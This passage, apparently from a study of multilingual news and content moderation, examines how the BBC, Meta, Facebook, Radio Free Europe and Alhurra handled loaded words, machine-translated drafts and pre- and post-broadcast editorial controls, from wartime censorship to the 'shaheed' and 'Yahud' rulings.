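Keeping coverage consistent across languages is harder when the BBC's audiences support different sides in a war. *Transediting necropolitics BBC's Arabic and English coverage of Gaza's digital blackout* (2026) compares two BBC reports on the loss of telephone and internet connections in Gaza in October 2023. According to the paper, the English report presented the blackout as a humanitarian problem with a technical cause. The Arabic report emphasized the Israeli military's role, described the blackout as part of the siege, and used language of prayer and resilience.

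This divergence is much greater than any in the Obama story because it concerns who was responsible. But one report in each language cannot show how the two services usually covered the war. The paper is also openly critical, describing Israel's conduct as the exercise of power over life and death and treating the English version as the one that hides the truth. Critics on the other side of the dispute over BBC Arabic could cite the same two reports as evidence that the Arabic version was slanted.

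Comparing the English and Arabic reports shows that they differ. To find out which of them, if either, met the BBC's standard of accuracy, an editor would have to know what evidence the BBC had about the cause of the blackout when it published each one. If it had good evidence that Israel was responsible, the English report left out the most important fact, and if it did not, the Arabic report went too far.

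### Machine translation as the first draft

BBC News Labs, the corporation's team for experimental tools, has worked on automating parts of this process since 2014. Editors were unenthusiastic at first. *How the BBC uses virtual voiceover translation to reach a multilingual audience* recounts that some described an early project, which gave translated videos a computer voice, as a "robots' invasion". In a later EU-funded project, the BBC and Deutsche Welle wanted software to produce a first draft for journalists to rework, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

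BBC News Labs' prototype *Frank* reversed the direction of central copy. It translated articles from the language services into English and collected them on one page, where a journalist in another service could pick a story and have it translated again. A good Swahili report could then reach Serbian readers without an English newsroom commissioning it. The translations could also have given managers an easy way to see what their services published, but Frank was poorly suited to this. Its developers filtered out routine news updates because digital editors already had plenty of stories about death and destruction, and those updates include much of the reporting most likely to cause a dispute.

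Slator's trade-press report *BBC Machine Translation* describes how News Labs tested in 2023 whether correcting a machine's draft was quicker than translating from scratch. Language teams nominated evaluators, who worked through about 45,000 words in Arabic, French, Brazilian Portuguese and Spanish. The tasks were translation from and into English, and transcription of speech in the four languages. The evaluators timed their corrections and scored each sample from 0 to 100, with a bright graduate starting a work placement as the benchmark. They then sorted the corrections into major errors (those that could affect the meaning), minor errors and improvements of style.

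Machine translation cut translation time by about a third, especially between closely related languages. Automatic transcription with human correction was about four times as fast as typing out a recording. News Labs shortlisted two systems for each language but did not name them publicly. The evaluators sometimes disagreed in their scores, and the four languages were easy cases because software has plenty of text in each to learn from. CNTI's *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism*, a research briefing, still found significant gaps for languages with little text available, although the tools were improving rapidly.

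The BBC's Polish service, which opened in 2025, made machine-translated drafts a regular part of production. The Spanish, Brazilian and French-language African services had used them occasionally before then. The Polish service's four journalists choose stories from the BBC's existing output and have software translate them. They may then add Polish figures or a Polish expert, and they also publish some original work. Fiona Crack, then deputy global director of BBC News, said in Tobitt's *Inside the pilot BBC World Service website using AI translation* that journalists see and approve everything before it is published and that articles translated by AI are labelled.

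The Polish service thus relies on central copy much as the small services did in 2008, but has more freedom to alter it than the Hindi staff had at Bush House. Software also removes one reason the Tamil story was so short. If a machine draft saves a third of the work, as in the 2023 tests, a journalist can produce a 550-word story in the time that about 370 words would otherwise take. Newer software may save more. The journalist must still check every sentence, though, so a longer story takes longer to check.

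A Polish journalist who checks only the Polish draft will catch clumsy grammar but may miss a fluent sentence that turns a plan into a decision, as the Turkish trans-editor's did with North Korea. To catch that, the journalist has to read the English as well, which takes longer. Crack's assurance that journalists have "seen and okayed" each piece could describe either method. In the BBC's earlier experiments, the native speaker's job included improving the draft's grammar and syntax.

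In May 2026 the BBC announced similar pilots in Hungarian and Romanian, to open that June under a single editorial lead, again with labels and human oversight. The announcement, AIB's *BBC World Service to launch Hungarian and Romanian services* (2026), put the Polish service's average weekly reach at 537,000 since its launch and 808,000 in the most recent quarter. It gave no figures for translation errors in the machine's drafts or in the articles journalists had approved.

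## Rulings on words that carry different meanings

A journalist on deadline can't consult a committee about every loaded word, so someone has to settle the common ones in advance. The BBC World Service and the BBC's College of Journalism produced style guides for this purpose in Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, French, Russian and Urdu. The guides help journalists recognise loaded words, settle on one equivalent for a new term and pronounce it consistently. Only BBC staff could use them until the BBC put them on its public websites, according to the broadcasting association AIB.

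The guides also cover differences in usage between countries that share a language. A French bulletin for Africa reaches people in Kinshasa who say *septante* for seventy and people in Dakar who say *soixante-dix*. Different words for numbers rarely offend anyone, but the name of a rebel group may sound neutral in one country and partisan in another.

BBC journalists working in each language refined the advice over many years. Now that the guides are public, listeners and other journalists can challenge it.

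These guides mostly cover words that BBC staff choose themselves. If a guide rules out the partisan name for Orva, the journalist can write "the disputed town" with little loss of meaning. Replacing a word is harder when the BBC is quoting someone who used it.

### "Yahud" in English translation

In February 2013 the BBC's Gaza correspondent, Jon Donnison, reported that schools run by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, were teaching Hebrew as "the language of the enemy". A 15-year-old girl spoke about meeting "al-Yahud", which literally means "the Jews". In the English voice-over on Radio 4, this became "an Israeli". A listener complained that the translation was inaccurate. The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit disagreed, and so did the Editorial Standards Committee of the BBC Trust, then the corporation's governing body.

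The committee's reasons appear at length in BBC Watch's *BBC Trust ESC rules no requirement to translate accurately* (2013), a critical article on a campaign site. The committee held that the guidelines did not require word-for-word translation without regard to context. The girl was talking about crossing the border into Israel, and Donnison had asked Israeli and Palestinian colleagues for advice. In other interviews he had asked Palestinians what they meant by the word, and they nearly always said they meant Israelis. The committee also found that the translation did not soften the girl's hostility. BBC Watch replied that editors were replacing her words with their own reading, and pointed to the antisemitism in Hamas's charter.

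In 2013, the committee ruled on a single sentence, after hearing how one reporter had checked it. The documentary *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, broadcast in February 2025, relied on that ruling throughout. Before the broadcast, its makers took expert advice based on the ruling and on later decisions by the complaints unit. The film translated "Yahud" as "Israelis" or "Israeli forces", and in one passage "jihad against the Jews" became "fighting Israeli forces".

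The BBC soon withdrew the film because its 13-year-old narrator's father was a deputy minister in the Hamas-run government. Peter Johnston, the BBC's director of editorial complaints and reviews, investigated and in July 2025 found a breach of the guidelines over the narrator's father. His team considered 5,000 documents and 150 hours of footage, according to BBC News' *BBC Gaza documentary breached guidelines, review finds*. The broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, reached a similar conclusion in October, as Wilkins (2025) reports in *BBC's Panorama documentary "Gaza*. Viewers had also complained about the translation of "Yahud", but neither finding rested on it.

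The Board of Deputies of British Jews had asked the BBC to change its policy on the word "Yahud". Johnston defended the film's translations but recommended a new rule, which the BBC adopted in an action plan. Programme makers should translate "Yahud" literally by default. Anyone who wants to translate it differently must refer the decision to a senior executive editor, and the programme should explain it to the audience wherever possible. The rule covers translation into English, so it does not settle how the Persian or Turkish service should translate the same interview.

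The Jewish Leadership Council welcomed the change. Its chief executive, Claudia Mendoza, said it was not the BBC's job "to sanitise language to hide antisemitism", according to Jewish News' *Gaza documentary breached BBC editorial guidelines of accuracy, review finds*. David Grom and Hadar Sela of the media-monitoring group CAMERA were less satisfied. In Jewish News' *When does 'Jew' not mean Jew*, they argued that Gazan Arabic has separate words for soldiers, Israelis and Zionists, so a speaker who says "Yahud" has chosen not to use them. They accepted that Gazans use the word for the Israeli army, but attributed this to a worldview that does not distinguish the army from Jews in general. They also thought the exception too easy to use, because editors can invoke it whenever they believe a literal translation would mislead viewers about the speaker's motives.

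The BBC argues for a freer translation because listeners want to know whom the speaker is talking about. A child who says "the Jews bombed our street" means the Israeli air force, but a British viewer who hears a literal translation may think she is blaming Jews everywhere. She may be, but a word she uses out of habit is weak evidence of that. The argument is much less convincing for "jihad against the Jews", where the translation removed the religious language from both halves of the phrase.

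A practical advantage of the literal default is that viewers can see the difficulty. If a subtitle uses "the Jews" and the narrator explains that Gazans often use the word for Israeli soldiers, viewers can judge the explanation for themselves. Only viewers who understand Arabic would know that the speaker used a different word if the subtitle were "Israeli forces".

Johnston also recommended that a wider review of the BBC's Middle East coverage look at the word again, with outside help. The BBC had announced that review in March 2025 but took nearly 21 months to launch it, according to *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage* (Katz, 2026). On 2 December 2026 it named Sir Jonathan Stephens, a former senior civil servant, as chair. The panel will examine output up to October 2025, according to *BBC confirms launch of independent review into its Israeli-Palestinian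 conflict output* (Sugarman, 2026). At most three months of that output was made under the new default, which gives the panel very little evidence of how often editors use the exception.

### "Kalar" and the Burmese word for chair

Facebook made a simpler mistake in Myanmar. "Kalar" is a Burmese word for people of South Asian origin, and people often use it as a slur against Muslims. In May 2017, when hostility to Muslims was rising, Facebook began removing posts that contained the word and suspending the people who wrote them.

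The characters that spell the slur *kalar* also occur in several harmless words. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word 'Kalar' in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) lists *kalar htaing* (chair), *kalar pae* (split pea), *kalar oat* (camel) and *kalarkaar* (curtain). One user, Yarzar Soe-Oo, said Facebook had suspended him for a joke about eating Indian bean soup while sitting in a chair, a sentence that contains the characters twice. *Who Owns a Word?*, by the digital-rights group EFF, retells his case. Dozens of people reported temporary bans, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook 'ban' of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*.

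Anyone who reads Burmese could have predicted that Facebook would wrongly remove posts about chairs and camels, and a short list of exceptions would have prevented most of these errors. But Facebook also removed posts by people who were discussing the slur or objecting to it. These posts contained the banned word itself, so someone had to read the sentence, not just check a dictionary, to distinguish them from abusive posts.

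The company's stated policy recognised this. Richard Allan, one of its policy executives, wrote that year that deciding whether a word was hate speech required context. The removals also damaged Facebook's relations with people it needed. Angry users blamed the bans on local volunteers who had been helping it find dangerous posts, as WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* recounts.

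### The several meanings of "shaheed"

Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" was more deliberate and affected far more people. The company told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

The Arabic word "shaheed" can refer to a witness, someone who dies performing a religious duty, a soldier killed in war or the victim of a natural disaster. It is also a first name, and many other languages have borrowed the word. New Zealand's government has used the plural for the people murdered in the Christchurch mosques. Extremists use it to honour people who died carrying out terrorist attacks.

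Meta took "shaheed" to mean "martyr" and treated it as praise. It therefore removed any post that applied the word to someone on its list of dangerous individuals. Meta keeps this list secret but bases it partly on American government lists. It did not apply its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. The public rules hardly mentioned any of this. One example of forbidden praise in the English version called a convicted American terrorist a "martyr". The Arabic version used "shaheed" in the same example, although the Arabic word has a much wider range of meanings.

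The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) describes posts that Meta would remove under this rule. In one, a resident complains about the state of a road named after a listed person, and the road's name includes "shaheed". In another, a human rights campaigner condemns the summary execution of a listed man and calls him "shaheed". In a third, a government uses the word in a press release confirming a death. The rule also made mistaken removal more likely for posts it did not cover, such as one in which a family mourns a relative as "shaheed" and names the terrorists who killed him.

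Meta began to review the rule in 2020 and consulted more than 40 outside people and organisations, but could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it asked the Oversight Board to choose between keeping the ban and two looser rules. Under both looser rules, moderators would check the rest of the post for six "signals of violence" that Meta proposed.

The Board had almost finished its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It postponed publication to check whether its conclusions still held during the war, and commissioned a study of how people were using the word. Of more than 12,000 public posts, only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed person or group. The sample makes the word look safer than it was, because researchers could not see posts that Meta had already removed. But Meta, which could see the removed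 posts, told the Board that it had found no change in how people used the word.

In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to end the ban. It said Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Even then, the exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation should apply. The Board rejected three other signals Meta had proposed, including references to military language, as too broad.

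Some groups that monitor antisemitism opposed the change. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that it could spread support for terrorism and cause violence offline. The Board had found no research connecting the word with an increase in violence, though a desire for martyrdom had played a part in individual cases. The lack of research does not prove that the word is harmless, but the Board weighed the speculative benefit of removing posts against the certainty that Meta was removing innocent ones. It also pointed out that posts glorifying terrorism would remain forbidden.

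Meta first tested the advice on real posts from countries where people often use the word, to see what it would miss with three signals instead of six. In July 2024 it accepted the Board's version, reporting in *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much other speech. Outsiders cannot check this because Meta refused to publish the accuracy of its classifiers for each language. SMEX, a digital-rights group, also complained that Meta still kept its lists of dangerous people and forbidden phrases secret.

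The Board's data team later found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5 per cent. Meta published the figure in *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*. The increase is consistent with fewer removals, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out a change in the news as the cause. It also does not measure how many of the additional posts were harmless.

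The Board warned Meta not to apply its conclusions automatically to the English word "martyr", whose meaning varies less. A translator who applied the new rule for the Arabic word to "martyr" would repeat the original mistake of treating the two words as equivalent.

### "Marg bar" and the question of who is in danger

A phrase that mentions death is not always a threat. In Persian, "marg bar" literally means "death to", but protesters have long shouted it at governments to mean "down with". In July 2022 a Facebook user applied it to Iran's "anti-women Islamic government" and its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The post included a cartoon in which Khamenei's beard formed a fist around a chained and blindfolded woman.

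A moderator removed the post as a threat. The user could not post anything for seven days or take part in groups for thirty, and Meta's software closed the appeal before anyone had read it. Meta restored the post in August, after the Oversight Board had taken up the case. By then the user had missed the government's "National Day of Hijab and Chastity", which critics use to protest against compulsory veiling.

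The moderator had followed instructions. Meta generally allowed "death to" statements because it regarded them as exaggeration, but its internal guidance required moderators to remove them if the target was a "high-risk person". This group included heads of state, election candidates, journalists and people who had survived assassination attempts. The public rules did not mention the exception. Meta allowed "down with" against anybody, so whether its rules treated the post as permitted criticism or a death threat depended on how two Persian words were translated.

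The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) found that the post had broken no rule. Linguists had told the Board that Iranians commonly used the slogan to criticise the regime, and nothing in the post suggested a plan to hurt Khamenei, whom the state protected. But the Board refused to declare "marg bar" ("death to") harmless in general. It said the same words about the novelist Salman Rushdie would be different, because an Iranian religious ruling had called for his death and people had recently tried to kill him. It also would not excuse the use of "death to" in English during the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, because the politicians inside were in obvious danger and English speakers do not normally use the phrase as a political slogan.

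A Persian dictionary is therefore enough to learn that the phrase can mean "down with", but the danger to the target also matters. Judging how that danger differs between Khamenei and Rushdie requires political knowledge, which a moderator may not have and which can become outdated overnight.

On 23 January 2023 Meta allowed the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" in the context of the ongoing protests in Iran and began to reverse the penalties it had imposed, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*. The Board later counted about 30 per cent more Instagram posts with the slogan than before its decision, but found no statistically significant change in Facebook groups and pages, as Meta reports in *Empowering Political Speech During Protests*.

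### Word lists and contextual rules

A list of forbidden words helps a company with thousands of moderators make quick, consistent decisions. Two moderators who apply it will usually reach the same answer, whatever they think of Khamenei. If they have to judge a writer's intention instead, their politics may influence them, and their managers may be unable to check the reasoning in Persian or Burmese. Meta told the Board that it needed clear rules for this reason, and accepted that it would sometimes remove harmless speech by applying them.

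Such a list works best when a word has hardly any innocent uses in the language concerned. It can also work when the writer knows about the rule and can easily choose another word, as a BBC journalist with a style guide can. Neither condition held in Myanmar. Burmese speakers had no easy substitute for the everyday word for "chair" and no reason to expect a ban for using it.

When a word has several common meanings, somebody has to consider the context, but it doesn't have to be the moderator. For "shaheed", the Board spent a year consulting linguists, counterterrorism experts and people the rule had affected, then reduced what it had learned to three signals that a moderator can look for in a post. For "marg bar", it specified a target and an occasion. Both results are still lists of a kind, but with more conditions. They keep much of the speed of a simple ban and avoid its most predictable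 errors, but they can't cover every use. Meta doubted that moderators could consistently tell whether a post with "shaheed" and a photograph of an armed man was neutral discussion.

Rulings like these also go out of date. The BBC relied on its 2013 decision about "Yahud" until a scandal over a different matter forced a review. Before the 2022 case, Meta had temporarily allowed "marg bar Khamenei" three times, during protests over fuel prices in 2019, around the 2021 election and during protests over water shortages that year. Meta became more reluctant to grant new permissions after critics attacked it for allowing "death to" statements about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

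In May 2022, as a compromise, Meta told its internal teams to remove the slogan without penalising the user. The instruction did not apply to ordinary moderators, so the person who posted the cartoon two months later got the full penalty. That September, after Jina Mahsa Amini died in police custody, Meta allowed the phrase "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother" but kept its ban on "marg bar Khamenei".

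The Board asked Meta to announce such permissions and their expiry dates. Meta agreed to publish only the number it grants each year. An Iranian who had often seen the slogan on Facebook during the water protests could therefore post it a year later without knowing that Meta again considered it a threat.

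## Control before publication

Meta rules on a slogan after someone has posted it, whereas a broadcaster that checks material before publication needs a reviewer who knows the language and the country's politics and can finish the review before the programme starts.

### Scripts and the switch censor

The BBC used the strictest form of this control in the Second World War. In May 1940, as German troops advanced through France, British officials feared that enemy agents would slip messages into broadcasts. On 23 May Frederick Ogilvie, the BBC's director general, explained the safeguards to the Ministry of Information, which handled wartime publicity and censorship. The ministry's minutes, *Policy Committee* (1940), describe two checks on foreign-language programmes. Speakers submitted their scripts, and a "switch censor" who knew enough of the language could cut the transmission during the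 broadcast.

The first reader had to judge the script, while the switch censor mainly had to notice when the speaker departed from it. Noticing a departure takes less judgement but has to happen within seconds. If a speaker had added the names of the two dead men to an approved script about Orva, the switch censor could have stopped him at the first name. But if the first reader had approved a script that used the partisan name for the town, that name would have gone out.

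The committee only told the BBC to make sure the existing arrangements were in full operation. Ogilvie, who had mentioned the "considerable alien element" in the BBC's headquarters, agreed to discuss a review of the staff with MI5, the security service. But the people best able to check a broadcast in Czech or Polish were presumably often exiles themselves, so the BBC had to trust some foreigners to supervise others.

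The government also influenced the content of scripts. According to MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*, the BBC had agreed to follow the minister's directions on anything to do with the war effort. One minister, Duff Cooper, used this power to make the BBC air a speaker despite its concern that the script might be libellous. The BBC's *The Secret War* describes how several government bodies competed for influence over broadcasts to Europe. One of them, the Political Warfare Executive, sent the Polish Service directives on what to cover and how.

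Morriss (2016), in *The BBC Polish Service during World War II*, examined these directives alongside the surviving bulletins. She found that the service tried to be neutral in disputes between Poland and the Soviet Union by leaving material out rather than giving both sides. The broadcasts stopped covering subjects that might offend Stalin, by then Britain's ally. After the Allied leaders reached a secret agreement at Tehran in 1943, British officials tried to use the service to persuade the Polish resistance to accept Stalin's demands.

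Poles under German occupation risked execution to hear the Polish Service's bulletins. They could have listened every night and heard nothing false, yet never learned that London had cut an argument about Poland's territory. Control before publication made sure the Polish Service followed British policy, but in this case that policy caused the slant in its coverage.

In the broadcasts to Yugoslavia, the checks failed. *Overseas programming*, a page of the BBC's own history, describes how pro-government spokesmen would arrive too late for anyone to check their scripts. They read out the names of people who, the BBC later learned, were on a list for assassination. With the programme about to start, the staff had to let the men speak or leave a gap in the schedule. A switch censor could have cut them off, but a list of names would have sounded harmless to anyone who did not know its purpose.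 A rule against broadcasting unchecked scripts would have been safer, and the staff could have applied it without knowing anything about Yugoslav politics.

Such a rule would not have helped the Czech service. The service named newspaper editors who were working with the Germans, and soon afterwards learned that several of them had apparently been poisoned at a banquet, one fatally. Nothing suggests the names were wrong or that anyone had skipped a check. The danger was what some listeners might do with accurate information, and someone reading the script in London would have found that hard to predict.

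The controls also took time, and the BBC was sometimes pleased when someone went ahead without them. Maurice Latey of the German service scorned a peace offer from Hitler before the British government had considered it. The next morning's headlines reported that the BBC had rejected the offer. Latey expected trouble at work but found a congratulatory note from his boss.

### Guidance without approval

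Radio Free Europe (RFE) gave its language services, called desks, much more freedom. The CIA funded the station covertly through the Free Europe Committee, a nominally private body. RFE and the committee had their headquarters in New York, but RFE's émigré journalists worked in Munich. American managers sent the desks written "guidances" that set the main themes of editorial policy. The head of each desk was responsible for its programmes, and the Americans did not approve scripts in advance.

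Johnson's *Setting the Record Straight* (2006) reconstructs how this worked in 1956 from the station's archives. Johnson spent nearly half his career at RFE and its successor, though he had no connection with the events in Hungary. He quotes a 1952 memorandum by William Griffith, later the political adviser in Munich, who wanted the exiles treated as equal partners because they "by necessity know more about how to talk to their own people". The American managers also had a practical reason to leave the scripts to the desks, since in 1956 only one of them, William Rademaekers, spoke Hungarian.

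RFE's guidance was clear on the most dangerous subject, Western support for resistance. In 1952, when American presidential candidates spoke of liberating Eastern Europe, RFE told its desks not to use any part of these speeches to encourage active resistance in the expectation of Western support. In March 1956 it repeated that the West was unlikely to take military action. The Hungarian desk generally complied until October, and its commentaries called for gradual reform.

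### Hungary in 1956

On 23 October students demonstrated in Budapest, the security forces fired on protesters, and Soviet troops moved in as the violence spread. Imre Nagy, a reform-minded communist, became prime minister. Little independent news got out of the country in the first days, and people abroad wrongly believed that Nagy had called in the Soviet army.

In guidance dated 25 October, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, the CIA asked RFE not to prejudge Nagy. Three days later, RFE's New York office told Munich to avoid supporting individual politicians. That instruction did not forbid attacking them, and many of the desk's commentaries denounced Nagy in personal and abusive terms.

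The desk also gave military advice. On 29 October a committee of American officials warned against telling the rebels how to fight. The next day the desk broadcast programmes containing such advice, including one in which a freelance contributor described how to make a Molotov cocktail.

RFE's New York office took a week or more to notice the attacks on Nagy. Its reviewers summarised some of the commentaries in a report dated 29 October, and a Yugoslav official complained about RFE's broadcasts to an American diplomat on 31 October. On 2 November the New York office ordered Munich to stop taking sides for or against politicians. The next day the station's director, Egan, complained of "serious if not flagrant violations" and told the American managers in Munich to review programmes before broadcast.

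The order came too late to stop the most notorious programme. On 4 November, as the Soviet army attacked again, the editor Zoltan Thury presented a review of the Western press. He quoted a prediction in the London *Observer* that pressure on the United States to send military help would become inevitable. He then added that people in Western capitals expected a "practical manifestation" of sympathy "at any hour". The next day the managers in Munich defended the desk but admitted that a few programmes had been inadvisable.

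Griffith's internal review, finished in December, covered 308 programmes from the month after 23 October, about 70 per cent of the desk's output excluding news bulletins. He graded 78 programmes A, 93 B, 81 C, 37 D and 19 F. More than half were good or excellent and 18 per cent were poor or worse, but he concluded that the weaker programmes had overshadowed the good ones. He found few outright breaches of policy but a great deal of rhetoric and emotion. Johnson counts four programmes that clearly broke the written guidance, Thury's and three that gave military advice.

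Griffith's own office had helped guide the desk he reviewed. He did not count the abuse of Nagy as a breach of policy, although Johnson thinks it plainly was one. His review did not cover the hourly news bulletins. Johnson sampled a few and found them sober and competent.

When the journalists were graded individually, three senior editors among the 26 main writers averaged a D. Two of the weakest, Laszlo Bery and Imre Mikes, wrote good commentaries before and after the uprising. RFE relied on senior editors like these to restrain everybody else. The head of the desk was ill, and his deputies also performed badly. Once these people were carried away by the revolution, nobody else in Munich could stop them, because the managers could not follow the broadcasts and had diverted some of their translators to cover rebel radio stations inside Hungary.

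RFE's Polish desk worked under the same system during that autumn's crisis in Poland and did very well. Reviewers who read 255 of its scripts praised its discipline and reserve. Its task was easier because Poland avoided a war, but Johnson also points to differences between the staffs. Many of the Poles had fought in the wartime resistance and were used to discipline. Most of the Hungarians were further to the right than the revolutionaries they addressed, and an internal report described the senior editors as out of touch with their country. RFE had given the desks autonomy because of their local knowledge, but much of the Hungarian desk's knowledge was out of date.

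Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet Union, took a more cautious approach to the same crisis. Its president, Howland Sargeant, limited the Russian programmes to news and banned both original commentary and quotations from opinion pieces in the foreign press. The staff in Munich resented the order but obeyed it. The State Department endorsed the ban, while the CIA officer responsible for the station objected to avoiding all commentary, according to the archive's summary of the CIA's *Guidance to Radio Liberation from New York on Satellite Situation* (1956).

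Even a manager who knew no Russian could enforce Sargeant's order, because a programme schedule shows whether a station is broadcasting commentary, though not whether the commentary is abusive. But the order also meant that Soviet soldiers in Hungary, for whom some of the programmes were intended, heard the news without any explanation of it.

### How far the broadcasts encouraged the uprising

Three weeks after the Soviet attack, Meyer told the head of the CIA in *Review of Radio Free Europe Hungarian Broadcasts* (1956) that the station had neither incited the revolution nor promised military intervention. The CIA was judging its own project, but Johnson reached a similar conclusion fifty years later. Among more than 500 programmes from the critical month, he found only one, Thury's, that suggested military help was coming.

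Many Hungarians had nevertheless expected help. RFE commissioned a survey of 1,000 refugees in Austria, and half the respondents thought American broadcasts had given the impression that the United States was willing to fight for Hungary. Byrne (2002), introducing a collection of declassified documents, writes that the broadcasts sometimes encouraged the rebels to believe that Western support was imminent.

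Some listeners may have confused RFE with other stations, such as Radio Madrid, which urged Hungarians to keep fighting and said Western volunteers were massing on the border. But Johnson's main explanation is that accurate reporting raised false hopes. RFE reported a rally in New York, blood donations in Munich and speeches at the United Nations. People under fire concluded that so much sympathy would lead to action. RFE/RL (2016) also blames the tone of some commentaries and the very existence of the broadcasts.

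If Johnson is right, approving scripts would have solved only part of the problem. A careful reviewer would have cut the Molotov cocktail and the abuse of Nagy, but would have had no reason to cut a true report about blood donations. The broadcasts also lacked a clear statement that no army was coming. Johnson argues that RFE could not make that promise on Washington's behalf, though he accepts that a commentary could have explained why intervention was unlikely. The BBC did explain this when Latey, by then one of its senior editors, told listeners in English and Hungarian, "We cannot intervene directly in the battle because that would mean World War".

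Another dispute concerns the broadcasts' effect on Moscow. *Caught with Jam on Our Fingers* (Granville, 2005) argued that RFE's activities probably precipitated the Soviet crackdown and increased the number of casualties. A year earlier, *Radio Free Europe's Impact on the Kremlin in the Hungarian Crisis* (Granville, 2004) had conceded that the evidence was not indisputable and relied on the sequence of events. Johnson objects that a sequence does not establish a cause. Soviet leaders already had reason for alarm, because their own diplomats, generals and secret police had reported that Hungary was bringing back a multi-party system and wanted to leave the Warsaw Pact. Johnson's case is stronger unless someone finds a Soviet document that ties the decision to the broadcasts.

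### The controls RFE added

In early 1957 RFE appointed a new head of the Hungarian desk and dismissed his predecessor's deputy and twelve others, including Thury. It kept Mikes off the air until mid-year. The CIA had written to the Free Europe Committee about control of the broadcasts and was dissatisfied with the reply, according to the Wilson Center.

RFE resisted calls for American managers to clear every programme before broadcast. Five hundred programmes a month is about seventeen a day, far too many for one Hungarian-speaking manager to read properly. Johnson also thinks that prior clearance would have ruined the broadcasts, because the exiles would no longer have been partners. Instead, RFE put more staff and money into reviewing programmes after broadcast, and in a crisis managers discussed the most important ones with the desk beforehand. Johnson judges that this worked well during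 the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Polish crisis of 1980-81.

Voice of America made a similar distinction for its news. Under the policy in the State Department's *Memorandum of Record* (1961), managers would review the length, emphasis and placement of stories after broadcast and use their findings as long-term guidance.

### Alhurra from 2006 to 2008

Alhurra's code of ethics, in force since March 2005, said the channel would not serve as a platform for terrorist organisations, but the channel had no reliable way to apply this rule before a programme went out. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Alhurra's Programming Policies and Procedures* (2008) found that the channel did not require scripts and that a report could go straight to a senior producer without review. Managers did not catch such problems afterwards either. The GAO, which audits federal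 spending for Congress, reported in 2006 that Alhurra had never completed the annual programme review its governing board expected.

On 7 December 2006 Alhurra broadcast a live speech by Hassan Nasrallah, leader of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, without comment or context. The channel told the inspector general that it had meant to show only a few minutes, but that a misunderstanding with the producer had let the speech run on. ProPublica reported that news director Larry Register had approved the live, unedited broadcast. Both accounts could be true if Register approved an excerpt and nobody told the producer when to stop.

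Even the length of the speech was disputed. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, told Congress that it had lasted 30 minutes and that commentary had followed, according to Israel National News. Register assured congressional staff that the channel had cut away. Mowbray, a columnist and fierce critic of the channel, reported that recordings sent to Congress contained the whole speech, which lasted 68 minutes. ProPublica put it at 67 minutes. Anyone with the recording could have timed the speech without knowing Arabic, so the lack of Arabic-speaking executives explains only part of the failure.

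A few days later, the reporter Ahmad Amin covered a conference of Holocaust deniers in Tehran and told viewers that Jews had provided no scientific evidence of the Holocaust. Only someone who understood Arabic could have caught this before broadcast, and the most senior executives did not. Alhurra's management later agreed that the report had broken the code. Executives told Congress in May 2007 that they had fired Amin, but he kept working for the sister station, Radio Sawa, until June 2008. A spokeswoman said the testimony had concerned only the television channel.

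Register resigned in June 2007 under pressure from Congress. His successor, Nassif, spoke Arabic, and Alhurra gave him a central role in its new controls. He or his deputy for the task had to approve all live coverage in advance, and a revised code specifically required approval for live speeches and interviews with people designated as terrorists. A three-person assignments desk began to review scripts and then the finished reports. Nassif also monitored the channel's sound on his telephone.

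These controls would probably have kept the Nasrallah speech off the air. But the inspector general was concerned that Nassif had no alternate. Alhurra staffed its newsroom only 18 hours a day, and for the other six it relied on its news director's promise to answer his telephone.

A live debate cannot have an approved script, so an editor can only choose the guests and make sure that someone in the studio is able to challenge them. In May 2008 a Palestinian professor said on a discussion programme that Israel was a racist state committing a "holocaust" in Gaza. The governing board replied that such debates were meant to show different sides, including views the board disagreed with (The Washington Times, 2008).

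Outside researchers found weaknesses that Congress had largely missed. Native Arabic speakers coded 4,662 minutes of Alhurra's news and current affairs from November 2007, five months after Nassif took over, for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *An Evaluation of Alhurra Television Programming* (2008). More than 60 per cent of news stories lacked opposing views, and over 12 per cent of the news content contained unsubstantiated information. Congress had worried that the channel gave America's enemies a platform, but the study found that when Alhurra criticised a point of view, it was six times more likely to criticise an Arab or other non-Western one than a Western one. Arab journalists and academics who watched the channel for the study saw its reporting as slanted, particularly on Iraq and Israel.

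The study covered a single month, which the board chose, and ProPublica reported that the researchers were not allowed to interview Alhurra's staff. Alhurra asked the head of the broadcast journalism faculty at the University of Missouri for a second review, of its programmes from July 2008. His report, which the Broadcasting Board of Governors (2008) quoted in the channel's defence, found that Alhurra "does most things right most of the time", though it needed more training and editorial vigilance. The reviews covered different months, so the second may have been more favourable partly because the programmes had improved.

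Both reviews found that the staff needed stronger basic journalism skills. A switch censor can cut off a forbidden speaker but cannot supply an opposing view that the reporter never sought. An editor who reads the script can ask for that view, if there is time to make another call. Alhurra had begun training courses with two American universities, which would help reporters seek opposing views before a script reached the desk. According to ProPublica, a later inspector general's review found some positive organisational changes but continuing management problems, and the channel still could not measure its effectiveness.

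## Checks after publication

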